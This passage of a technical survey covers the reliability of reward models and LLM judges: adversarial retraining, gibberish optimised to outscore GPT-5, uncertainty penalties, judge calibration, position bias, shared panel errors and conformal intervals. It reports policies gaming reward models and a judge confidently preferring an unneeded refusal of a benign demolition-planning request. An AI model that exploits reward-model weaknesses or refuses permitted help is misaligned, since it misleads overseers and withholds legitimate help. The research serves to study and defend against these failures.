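Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks to repair their own reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as chosen and an adversarial response marked as rejected, and retrained the model from scratch. The added pairs needed no new human labels. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked.

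Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble's mean score, or with that mean minus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation. In the experiment with a gold model, however, the best score reached improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that the policy didn't get worse later. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed, at 84.0% against 83.3%, so the benchmark would not have shown the difference. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

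### Failures next to the widest margins

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) looks for a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. Its method, REFORM, steers a policy's choice of words with the scores of the reward model being tested. It steers a policy trained to write good responses towards low scores, and one trained on reversed preferences towards high scores. If the steering doesn't change which response people would prefer, the result is a good response that the reward model underrates or a bad one that it overrates. REFORM can in principle find errors that every member of an ensemble shares.

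They started from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, meaning those with the widest margins in favour of the chosen response, and kept the rewritten responses that reversed the model's ranking. A wide margin on a training pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will rank a similar pair correctly. This matters for data filters that treat wide-margin pairs as the safest.

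Adding these failures increased the training data by 10%. The retrained models generally lost less accuracy when the researchers made responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, though they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Each test had only 512 pairs, so the drops are about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

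The labels are the weak point. Pathmanathan and Huang used language models to check whether the rewritten responses were still good or bad, then trained on them without human comparisons. Any response that changed from good to bad, or from bad to good, during rewriting would train the reward model on a false preference. They don't claim that retraining protects against every kind of rewriting.

### How wide can a wrong margin be?

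Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, report the reward model's scores, which show how confident it was in a way that a count of reversed preferences doesn't. They trained policies to maximise the scores of the Skywork-Reward-V2 model that ranks first on RewardBench 2, in a set-up that turned everything the policies wrote into meaningless text. They compared the results from two versions of this set-up with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

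| Text | Average score | Average margin over GPT-5 | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | | |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −20.9 | 0% |
| Optimised gibberish, first version | 33.6 | +16.2 | 97.6% |
| Optimised gibberish, second version | 43.8 | +26.3 | 100% |

If these margins were log-odds, the first version of the gibberish would beat GPT-5's answer at odds of about 10 million to 1, and the second at about 260 billion to 1. Temperature scaling doesn't fix this. Dividing every margin by 65 would lower the model's confidence in the second version to 60%, but an ordinary margin of 2 would then give a confidence of just 51%.

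The model scored random tokens far below GPT-5's answers, so the high scores come from particular patterns that optimisation found, not from unfamiliarity alone. Ordinary RLHF is much less likely to reach these patterns because it starts from fluent text and usually penalises drift. This experiment used no such penalty. Still, the same Skywork model had done well on RM-Bench's hard pairs, so judging well when style is misleading doesn't rule out enormous errors elsewhere.

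Few studies measure confidence directly on adversarial responses. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a weakness of reward models. Its main measure is how often the good response scores higher, which depends on the sign of the margin but not its size.

There is also little evidence on judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which studies language models that judge whether responses are harmful, cites earlier findings that such judges are overconfident and that their calibration worsens on responses produced by attacks. It lists optimisation against a judge's scores as a threat that researchers had not yet studied for safety evaluations.

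*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) measures ECE before and after attacks, but it tests general language models that state their confidence in their own answers rather than reward models. On one confidence scale, ECE rose in most cases. For an overconfident Llama model it could fall, because the attacks lowered the stated confidence. A lower ECE after an attack may therefore only mean that the drop in confidence partly offset the model's existing overconfidence.

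### Penalising uncertain rewards

A common defence is to lower a response's reward when the reward model is uncertain about it, as the ensemble penalties in the previous section do. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies such a penalty to best-of-N sampling and states that it works only if it is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones.

If the reward model has the same uncertainty about all 16 equally good responses, the penalty lowers every score by the same amount, and the winner still leads an average response by 1.77. A penalty helps only if the overrated responses also have unusually high uncertainty. Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors shrinks the winner's lead to 0.79, which implies a 69% chance that it is preferred to an average response.

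Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common penalties from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a distribution, such as five ensemble scores with equal weight. An imagined adversary moves weight towards the low scores but pays a cost that rises with the size of the change. The value that the adversary settles on is

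r̃ = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r stands for each member's score and β sets the adversary's cost. When β is very large, the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested. The table compares the rules at β = 1. Its first and third responses are B and C from the previous section's example.

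| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member scores it high | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.52 | 1.22 |
| One member scores it low | 5, 5, 5, 5, −2 | 3.6 | −2 | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Every member overrates it | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 | 4.99 |

The first two responses have the same variance, so the variance penalty subtracts 3.92 from both. The full formula subtracts 1.18 from the first, where a single member gives a high score, and 3.99 from the second, where the single low score may indicate a real problem. The variance penalty puts the first response below all five of its scores, and no weighted average of those scores could be that low.

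In a small ensemble, one unusually low score can dominate the full formula, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance version as the default. However, five members give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of 71%. With 25 members, the error would still be 29%.

Reversing the signs in the formula gives a rule that *raises* the reward of uncertain responses. Hahami and colleagues derive this version using a Bayesian argument without an adversary. The case for penalising uncertainty therefore rests on assuming that something will exploit the reward model's errors. This is reasonable for a policy trained to raise its score, but it makes the penalised score a deliberately low estimate, not a calibrated one.

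None of these rules lowers the third response's score much. As Hahami and colleagues note, a penalty is useful only if the spread tracks epistemic uncertainty. If every member is confidently wrong about a response, a larger penalty mainly lowers the scores of other responses, including good ones that the members disagree on.

### A pessimistic reward model

Another approach builds the caution into the reward model itself, without an ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to pick the best of 64 responses. They then adjust the model to lower the scores of those picks relative to ordinary responses, while keeping it good at predicting the human preference labels. A response keeps a high score only if the labels support it. The method, called PET, can therefore correct a confident error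 that an ensemble's members share, unless the labels also favour the error. If annotators preferred longer summaries, for example, the model would still have to reward length to predict their labels.

The team tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with a billion parameters. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people.

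| How the scores were used | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a drift penalty | 7.2% | 40.8% |

Without a drift penalty, training on the ordinary reward model did very badly, while training on the pessimistic model gave the best result in the table. The ordinary model with a drift penalty did almost as well, at 40.2%. On this task, the pessimistic model mostly served the same purpose as the drift penalty, and using both was too cautious. The gain was clearer on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the researchers knew the true score. The pessimistic model reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary model with a drift penalty.

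The method lowers the scores of the selected responses whether or not they are overrated, so its margins need not be log-odds. Xu and colleagues tested whether the scores lead to better policies, not whether a margin of 2 means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that keeping a policy closer to its starting point as a precaution while it learns from a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when it later trains on its own responses.

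A distance-based penalty could in principle catch errors that the models in an ensemble share. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward of responses whose internal features are far from those of the starting model's responses, whether or not reward models would agree about them. But distance is an imperfect sign of error. In the summary experiment, without a drift penalty, the pessimistic reward model's best policy moved about ten times as far from its starting point in KL divergence as it did with one, and the judge preferred its summaries more often.

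## Is an LLM judge's confidence more reliable?

An LLM judge reads both responses together and can reason about them in writing, which is one reason to expect its confidence to be a better guide than a reward model's margin. In most studies, a judge's more confident verdicts are right more often, but its raw confidence is far too high. How well that confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones depends on the judge, the task and the way researchers measure it.

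### Four measures of confidence

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then choosing one. If a judge answers with a single token, A or B, the nearest counterpart to a margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of those two tokens:

gap = log P(A) − log P(B)

If A and B are the only possible answers, σ(gap) is the probability of A, just as the logistic formula turns a margin into a probability. A gap of 5 in either direction gives the favoured response a probability of 99.3%. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of this gap as the judge's confidence.

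Unlike a margin, the gap can change in size when the two responses are exchanged, because a judge reads them in a particular order. A reward model scores each response separately, so exchanging them only reverses the margin's sign. A judge's gap between responses A and C also doesn't have to equal the sum of its gaps between A and B and between B and C. A judge can therefore represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which no Bradley-Terry model can represent.

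A developer can instead ask the judge to state a probability, such as 80% for A. The developer can also run the judge several times and count the verdicts, so that 7 out of 10 for A suggests 70%, or run it twice, swapping the order of the responses, and trust only a verdict that stays the same. These alternatives matter because some companies hide token probabilities, as *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

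### What changes when the judge reasons first

For a judge that answers at once, the share of sampled verdicts for A approaches the token probability of A as the number of samples grows. The two can differ widely if the judge writes out its reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues write the probability of a reasoned judgment as a product:

P(reasoning and verdict) = P(reasoning) × P(verdict, given that reasoning)

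The probability of the verdict token depends on the reasoning the judge has already written, so it leaves out uncertainty about which reasoning the judge would write. Suppose the reasoning favours A in 70% of runs and B in the other 30%, and the final token follows the reasoning with 99% probability. Each run then shows 99% confidence in the answer its reasoning favours, but averaging the probability of A over many runs gives 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 70%. Nearly all the uncertainty in this example comes from the reasoning.

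Averaging over runs fixes this problem but measures only how consistent the judge is. A judge that makes the same mistake in every run will look certain by either method.

### Wider gaps, fewer errors

Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the gap before the judge reasons. They trained the judge, a version of Qwen3-14B (an open model from 2025), to give a quick verdict first. If the gap is below 5, the judge writes a short reflection and then a second verdict.

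The paper's main plot shows accuracy rising sharply with the gap, but it uses pairs from the judge's training data. This is less of a problem if the plot shows the model before that training, as it seems to. The appendix also has results on three benchmarks that were not in the training data, including JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers.

| Benchmark | Pairs with a gap of 5 or more | Errors on those pairs | Errors on the other pairs |
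|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% |

The gap does help predict errors. Even when we know only whether it is above or below 5, discrimination, measured as in the first section, is 0.73 on RewardBench, 0.67 on RM-Bench and 0.60 on JudgeBench. The team saw the same rising pattern on RewardBench and RM-Bench with six other open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, though the typical gap size varied by model.

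The gap is badly calibrated, however. If it were the log-odds that the verdict is correct, verdicts with a gap of 5 or more would be wrong at most 0.7% of the time. The actual error rates are 4 to 34 times as high. The same gap also corresponds to a different error rate on each benchmark, so no single formula for converting gaps to probabilities would be right for all three.

In one example of a confident error, a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property. One response refused to help, and the other explained how to plan a demolition safely. The judge preferred the refusal with a gap of 5.62, or 99.6% confidence, and chose it again when the researchers made it reflect. Reflection would have corrected 44% of the confident errors on RM-Bench, but only about 16% of those on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

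When the judge reflected only on pairs with small gaps, its accuracy rose from 90.5% to 92.4% on RewardBench and from 74.8% to 81.9% on RM-Bench. Based on the gains from reflecting on every pair, reflecting on the same number of randomly chosen pairs would have given about 91.3% and 78.7%. On JudgeBench, choosing pairs by gap raised accuracy from 65.2% to 69.1%, no better than the roughly 69.4% that random selection would have given. The paper compares its judge with ordinary reward models on accuracy but not on calibration, so it doesn't show whether a token gap is a better measure of confidence than a margin.

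### Stated probabilities and repeated samples

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a judge's token probabilities with the probabilities the judge stated on 490 pairs of chatbot responses. The paper doesn't name the judge for this comparison, but its main judge is an August 2025 version of GPT-5. For each method, the table sorts the pairs by the probability given to response A and shows how often A was better according to the reference labels.

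| Probability of A | Average stated | A was better | Average from tokens | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average error over the five rows is 12 percentage points for stated probabilities and 27 for token probabilities. This average counts every row equally, while the ordinary ECE weights each row by its number of pairs. Most of the token probabilities were below 20% or above 80%, so some of the middle rows must contain few pairs. The errors in the two outer rows were larger than the average, so the ordinary ECE for token probabilities would probably be higher than 27 points.

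Token probabilities didn't do much to separate the pairs where A was better from the rest either. As the judge's token probability for A rose from 3% to 98%, the share of pairs where A was better rose only from 31% to 61%. With stated probabilities, that share rose from 12% to 76%. Even so, the stated probabilities were far from calibrated. When the judge gave A about 69%, A was better in fewer than half of the pairs.

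Landesberg argues that a judge told to write only A or B is very confident in its choice even when it is wrong, while asking for a probability makes it deliberate about its uncertainty. But more deliberation doesn't always help. In another of the paper's tests, asking the judge to think step by step before scoring responses to 300 prompts lowered its accuracy at picking the best response from 39% to 35%.

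Repeated samples were useful in a more limited way. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 500 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and for 99% of the prompts at least two responses tied for the top score, so the margin between the top two was zero. The quality lost when the judge's pick wasn't the best response had a correlation of 0.01 with this margin, but 0.26 with both the spread of five repeated scores and the width of a 95% interval that the judge stated for each score.

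These measures mostly predict how serious an error will be rather than whether the judge will make one. The correlation between interval width and error was only 0.08. Prompts with a larger spread of scores even had slightly fewer errors, but those errors were more serious. The stated 95% intervals were also too narrow and contained the reference value only 74% of the time. A developer could use either measure to decide where a second opinion would be most valuable, but neither gives the probability that a verdict is wrong.

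### Verdicts that depend on the order

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters, from 2023 to 2025) which of two passages better answered a search query. They showed each pair in both orders and compared the verdicts with grades from human assessors. The table shows the results on the first of two datasets. The confidence columns give average token probabilities for only the pairs that got the same verdict in both orders.

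| Judge | Verdict changed with the order | Accuracy when it didn't change | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.7% | 89.5% | 98% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 84.7% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 87.8% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.4% | 92.7% | 97% | 95% |

Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. When the models graded single passages instead, its confidence was slightly higher for passages it wrongly called relevant (0.989) than for those it correctly called relevant (0.987).

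These averages show overconfidence, but the token gap could still be useful for ranking verdicts. Gaps of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%, which look almost the same. Dividing both gaps by 4 would change the probabilities to 73% and 88%. The difference between right and wrong verdicts might therefore be clearer in the gaps, which Zhu and colleagues used, than in the probabilities.

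The swap test was more informative. When the verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts is right, so running the judge only once gives a 50% chance of getting the right one. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 85 to 93% of the time across both datasets. A single verdict from Gemma, with the order chosen at random, would be right on about 72% of pairs.

Token probabilities didn't predict which verdicts would change when the order of the responses was swapped. In about three quarters of the contradictory pairs, the judge gave its choice more than 95% in both orders. A strong preference for one position can produce this pattern. Suppose a judge's gap is 1 in favour of response A, plus 4 in favour of whichever response comes first. With A first, the gap is 5 in favour of A, and the judge gives A 99%. With B first, the gap is 3 in favour of B, and the judge gives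 B 95%. Averaging the two gaps as 5 and −3 cancels the effect of position and leaves 1 in favour of A, or 73%.

Real position effects may not cancel completely. Swapping the order also can't reveal errors unrelated to position, such as a preference for longer passages. All four judges chose the worse passage in both orders for some pairs, from 4% of pairs for Qwen to 10% for Llama.

### One temperature per judge

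Hu tested six general-purpose models on content moderation, where a model decides whether to flag a text as unsafe. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are well behind today's leading models. The benchmark combines about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign, from seven existing datasets. Each model gave a verdict and stated its confidence from 1 to 10, and Hu also recorded the token probabilities.

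| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 19.7% | 16.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 36.8% | 18.9% |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six models, as in Landesberg's comparison. But for all six, token probabilities were better at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. A scale from 1 to 10 gives many items the same confidence, which probably limits how finely stated confidence can rank them. Agreement among five sampled answers ranked the verdicts less well than token probabilities did.

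Calibration is a poor guide to ranking, as OLMo's results show. Its stated confidence had the lowest ECE in the table. Yet if people reviewed the half of the items with the lowest token-probability confidence, OLMo's error rate would fall only from 32% on all items to 25% on the remaining half. Gemma's would fall from 17% to 8%.

Hu then fitted a temperature to each model's token gaps. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. At those temperatures, a gap of 5 means 86% confidence for OLMo but only 64% for Llama, while the raw formula gives 99.3% for both. A developer who replaces one judge with another therefore has to fit the temperature again.

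Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on held-out items from the same seven datasets, but it couldn't correct a model's tendency to favour one verdict. Llama flagged 85% of the benign items. Before the correction, its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, so a level of confidence that was about right for harmful items was far too high for benign ones. A single temperature pulls confidence towards 50% in both groups and doesn't change any verdict.

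The benchmark also includes DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B that reasons before it answers. Its token probabilities, taken after the reasoning, had an ECE of 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for Llama. If both models are overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence is their accuracy plus their ECE, or about 90% for Llama and 92% for the reasoning model. That would mean calibration improved because accuracy rose from 54% to 82%, while confidence stayed about the same.

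### Moving a correction to another domain

Afrin and Shihab, whose test of eight small judges is described in the fifth section, ran a larger audit with 13 judges and 1,176 transfers from one domain to another. Twelve of the judges were older open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

The stronger judges gave better probabilities before any correction. The average Brier score was 0.414 for the eight small judges, 0.299 for four better open models and 0.232 for Claude. Only Claude did better than a constant answer of 50%. A correction can also do more harm when the starting probabilities are better. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made Claude's Brier score worse by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount and never made it worse. These Platt scaling results come from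 one judge on eight small sets of questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The difference in accuracy between the two domains did not reliably predict a failed transfer. Its correlation with the change in the Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. The correlation dropped to 0.09 when a different language model wrote the answers.

Afrin and Shihab give a simple example of why accuracy is not enough. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. In one domain, those probabilities are exactly right. In another, 75% of the answers given the low probability are correct, and 25% of those given the high one. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, but the calibration error is zero in the first domain and 50 points in the second.

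They also built a statistical test that can reject a transferred correction with a guaranteed low rate of false alarms. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each domain, it detected only 13% of the corrections that were too inaccurate. Labels from a new domain are better used to fit a new temperature, which took only 16 labels in the earlier test.

### When every judge agrees

If one judge's confidence is unreliable, a developer could ask several judges and trust their agreement. This works only if they make different mistakes.

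Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this by comparing three fast, cheap LLM judges with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any text. The LLM judges, run in September 2026, were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, an open model with 27 billion parameters whose tested version came out in October 2026. All five used written criteria to grade essays, dialogues and chatbot answers that people had also graded.

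The researchers took the Decider's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong grade as the Decider in 218 of their 252 verdicts, or 86.5%. If the errors were independent, the expected share would have been 47.9%, based on how often each LLM judge gave that wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and human label. The median of the three LLM grades matched the Decider's wrong grade on 73 of the 84 errors. In a similar sample of Jev's errors, the median matched Jev's wrong grade on 82 of 84.

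A panel would therefore have confirmed most of these errors. To see how much shared errors can matter, suppose three judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 90% of questions, and a unanimous verdict is right 98% of the time. Now suppose all three misread the same 15% of questions and make independent errors on the rest, with each judge still right on 80% overall. The majority is then right on only 84% of questions, and a unanimous verdict is right 83% of the time. In this example, a two-to-one verdict is more likely to be right than a unanimous one, because the judges never split on the questions they all misread.

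Some of the 84 errors may not be real errors. Six of the seven datasets had several human raters per text, and the raters were unanimous on only 5 of their 72 errors. The LLM judges and the Decider may have shared a minority view. On a separate set of medical conversations, physicians had agreed on the right answer for all 12 of the Decider's most confident errors. The LLM judges repeated 44% of those errors, compared with an expected 25%. Shared errors were much less common here, but they still occurred.

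On the essays, the LLM judges repeated the Decider's exact grade slightly less often than expected, yet all 36 of their grades were wrong, often because they were even harsher than the Decider's. Counting identical answers can miss a bias that the judges share.

Using more expensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) reduced the share of repeated errors only from 86.5% to 79.8%. A panel's median grade was never significantly more accurate than its best judge's grade, with or without a decision model as a fourth member. That comparison slightly favours the single judge, because the researchers chose the best judge using the same texts they used for the comparison.

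The decision models' own confidence was a better guide than the panel's agreement might suggest. On six of the seven graded datasets, it tended to rank right grades above wrong ones, with discrimination of 0.57 to 0.70 for Jev and 0.60 to 0.78 for the Decider. On the seventh, the essays, it did no better than chance. The researchers measured calibration only on two datasets of yes-or-no criteria, where the ECE without recalibration was 6 to 10% for Jev and 8 to 15% for the Decider. But on all seven graded datasets, the LLM judges were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident, so a second opinion was least useful for catching those errors.

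## What do conformal methods guarantee about reward models and judges?

Conformal prediction works even if a judge's stated confidence is badly wrong. It compares the scores of a judge or reward model with human labels on held-out cases, then uses the errors to build an interval or set that contains the human answer at a chosen rate. This requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, and the intervals can still be too wide to be useful.

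### Ninety-nine errors

Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 5, and a developer wants intervals that contain the human rating 90% of the time. In split conformal prediction, the simplest conformal method, the developer collects 99 held-out answers with human ratings and records how far the judge's grade was from each rating. The developer then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, say 1.2. Every new interval is the judge's grade plus or minus 1.2, so a grade of 3.5 gives an interval from 2.3 to 4.7.

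This works because, if the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new answer's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it is added to the sorted list. It has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the interval contains the human rating. This holds however good or bad the judge is, but a worse judge makes larger errors and so gets wider intervals.

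With n labelled cases and a permitted miss rate α, the rule takes the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If no two errors are equal, the average coverage (the share of intervals that contain the human rating) is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

That average is over possible sets of labelled cases as well as new cases. With 99 labelled cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points, depending on which cases the developer collected. Coverage can also vary between types of prompt. If half the prompts are easy and half hard, the same half-width might cover 99% of the easy ones and only 81% of the hard ones.

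### Intervals for judges that give grades

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine conformal methods on judges that graded summaries and written reasoning. Most of the methods first learn to predict the human rating from the probability the judge gives each possible grade, then build an interval around that prediction. The midpoint of the interval was closer to the human ratings than the judge's own grade was.

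Coverage on the summaries was mostly near or above the 90% target. On four reasoning datasets of about 200 answers each, several methods fell short. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one of them, CHR, covered only 69 to 79% of the human ratings. These figures are averages over 30 random splits, so chance can't explain such a large gap, and the small size of the datasets alone shouldn't cause it. Some condition of the guarantee must have failed. For example, if a method fits its predictor and measures its errors on the same answers, the measured errors will be too small.

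Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used the simplest version of conformal prediction. They centred each interval on the judge's raw grade and kept the whole-number ratings inside it as the prediction set. They tested four judges on 240 summaries and four criteria, and all 16 combinations of judge and criterion reached 90% coverage. The average set contained about 3.0 of the five possible ratings for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and for consistency with the source text. They conclude that reliability depends more on the criterion than on the judge, and that judges can't be trusted on fluency and consistency.

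The earlier study suggests the opposite. Both studies used GPT-4o mini on summaries from the same dataset, so their results are roughly comparable. The table shows how many points each set spans, which is one less than the number of ratings in it. For example, a set of five ratings spans 4 points.

| Criterion | Width, Sheng and colleagues | Coverage | Width, Gupta and Kumar | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
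| Consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 3.76 | 94.2% |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 3.99 | 99.5% |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 2.17 | 92.8% |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 3.51 | 97.1% |

The first two widths come from R2CCP, one of the methods that learn to predict the rating. Consistency and fluency have the narrowest intervals in one study and the widest in the other, likely because nearly all the summaries are fluent, so people's ratings hardly vary. If a harsh judge gives 3 wherever people give 5, an interval centred on the raw grade needs a half-width of 2. A method that first learns how the judge's scale differs from the human one can correct for the difference. The two studies also used different prompts and rounded the human ratings differently, but the comparison suggests that a wide interval can come from the conformal method rather than the judge.

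Gupta and Kumar also propose using the size of a prediction set to decide which grades a person should check. Across all judges and criteria, set size had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the judge's error. Within single criteria the correlation was much weaker, at 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance, so much of the overall correlation comes from differences between criteria.

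The weakness comes from their formula, which gives every summary the same half-width for a given judge and criterion after calibration. The size of a set therefore depends only on the grade, and a set shrinks only where it would run past the end of the scale. With a half-width of 2, a grade of 3 gives a set of five ratings, a grade of 4 gives four, and a grade of 5 gives three. Different judges often gave large sets to the same summaries, which Gupta and Kumar take as a sign that those summaries are hard to judge. It could also mean that the judges gave them similar grades.

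*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of several judges by averaging their lower ends and their upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. For example, if three judges with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give intervals of 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and 2 to 5, the combined interval runs from 2.3 to 4.5. Averaging breaks the original guarantee, so Liu recalibrates on separate labelled data. He measures how far human ratings fall outside the combined intervals, then widens all the intervals by the amount needed to reach the target coverage.

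This second calibration widens the intervals to allow for mistakes that all the judges share, which a vote between them would miss. Liu reports more stable intervals than with a single judge. However, the second calibration uses only 10% of the data, or about 20 answers on the small reasoning datasets. With so few answers, the true coverage typically varies by about 6 percentage points from one sample to the next.

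### When the interval covers nearly the whole scale

An interval from 1 to 5 always contains a rating on a five-point scale, so it meets any coverage target but gives the developer no information. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found intervals nearly this wide for judges that grade answers about images. They tested three judges on 5,717 answers to 14 kinds of visual task, again with a 90% coverage target.

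| Judge | Coverage | Average width (maximum 4) | Width after adjusting to whole ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 90.0% | 3.05 | 3.60 |
| Phi-4 15B | 89.1% | 3.13 | 3.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 2.85 | 3.41 |

These intervals are valid, but they rule out very little. If fewer than 10% of the human ratings were 1, a fixed interval from 2 to 5, with a width of 3, would reach the target without a judge. The table shows R2CCP, which gave the best balance of coverage and width. After the adjustment to whole ratings, two of the other methods returned 1 to 5 for every answer.

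Gemini had the narrowest intervals even though it was the most overconfident judge, giving a single grade more than 99% probability in 83% of cases. Overconfidence did little harm because the method uses the judge's probabilities only as inputs for predicting the human rating and learns from labelled data how they relate to it.

Average interval widths ranged from 2.08 on questions about the aesthetics of images to 3.50 on infographics. Kumar and colleagues therefore also calibrated separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, which narrowed the intervals on the easy tasks and improved coverage on the hard ones. This guarantees coverage for each group but not for each answer, and it requires labelled data for every group.

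Better labels may help more than a better conformal method. With the same judge and method, intervals were 4.5 times narrower on a dataset of image captions, where each rating combined several people's views, than on the main benchmark, which had one annotator per answer. The benchmark's intervals also had to be wide enough to cover that annotator's taste, which no judge can predict exactly. The caption dataset contained only one kind of task, though, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

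### Judges that can abstain

A preference label is either A or B, so a conformal set for a pair contains A, B or both. A set with both always contains the correct label. If a judge returned both for half the pairs, it could be wrong on 20% of the others and still reach 90% coverage overall. Developers usually care about that 20%, because it is the error rate among the verdicts they use.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, try to control that rate by letting the judge abstain. Their method shows each pair to the judge in both orders and averages the two probabilities for response A. If A gets 99% when it comes first and 5% when it comes second, the average p is 52%. The method then calculates the entropy

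s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

which is 0.69 at p = 50%, its highest value, and 0.20 at p = 95%. SCOPE accepts a verdict if its entropy is below a threshold. Entropy always falls as p moves away from 50%, so a threshold on p itself would accept the same verdicts. The useful step is the averaging, which makes the judge look unsure when its choice depends on the order.

For a 10% error target, SCOPE sets the threshold using the largest group of low-entropy calibration pairs in which the number of errors plus one is at most 10% of the group's size. A group of 200 pairs can therefore contain up to 19 errors. The added one is a safety margin for the next, unseen pair.

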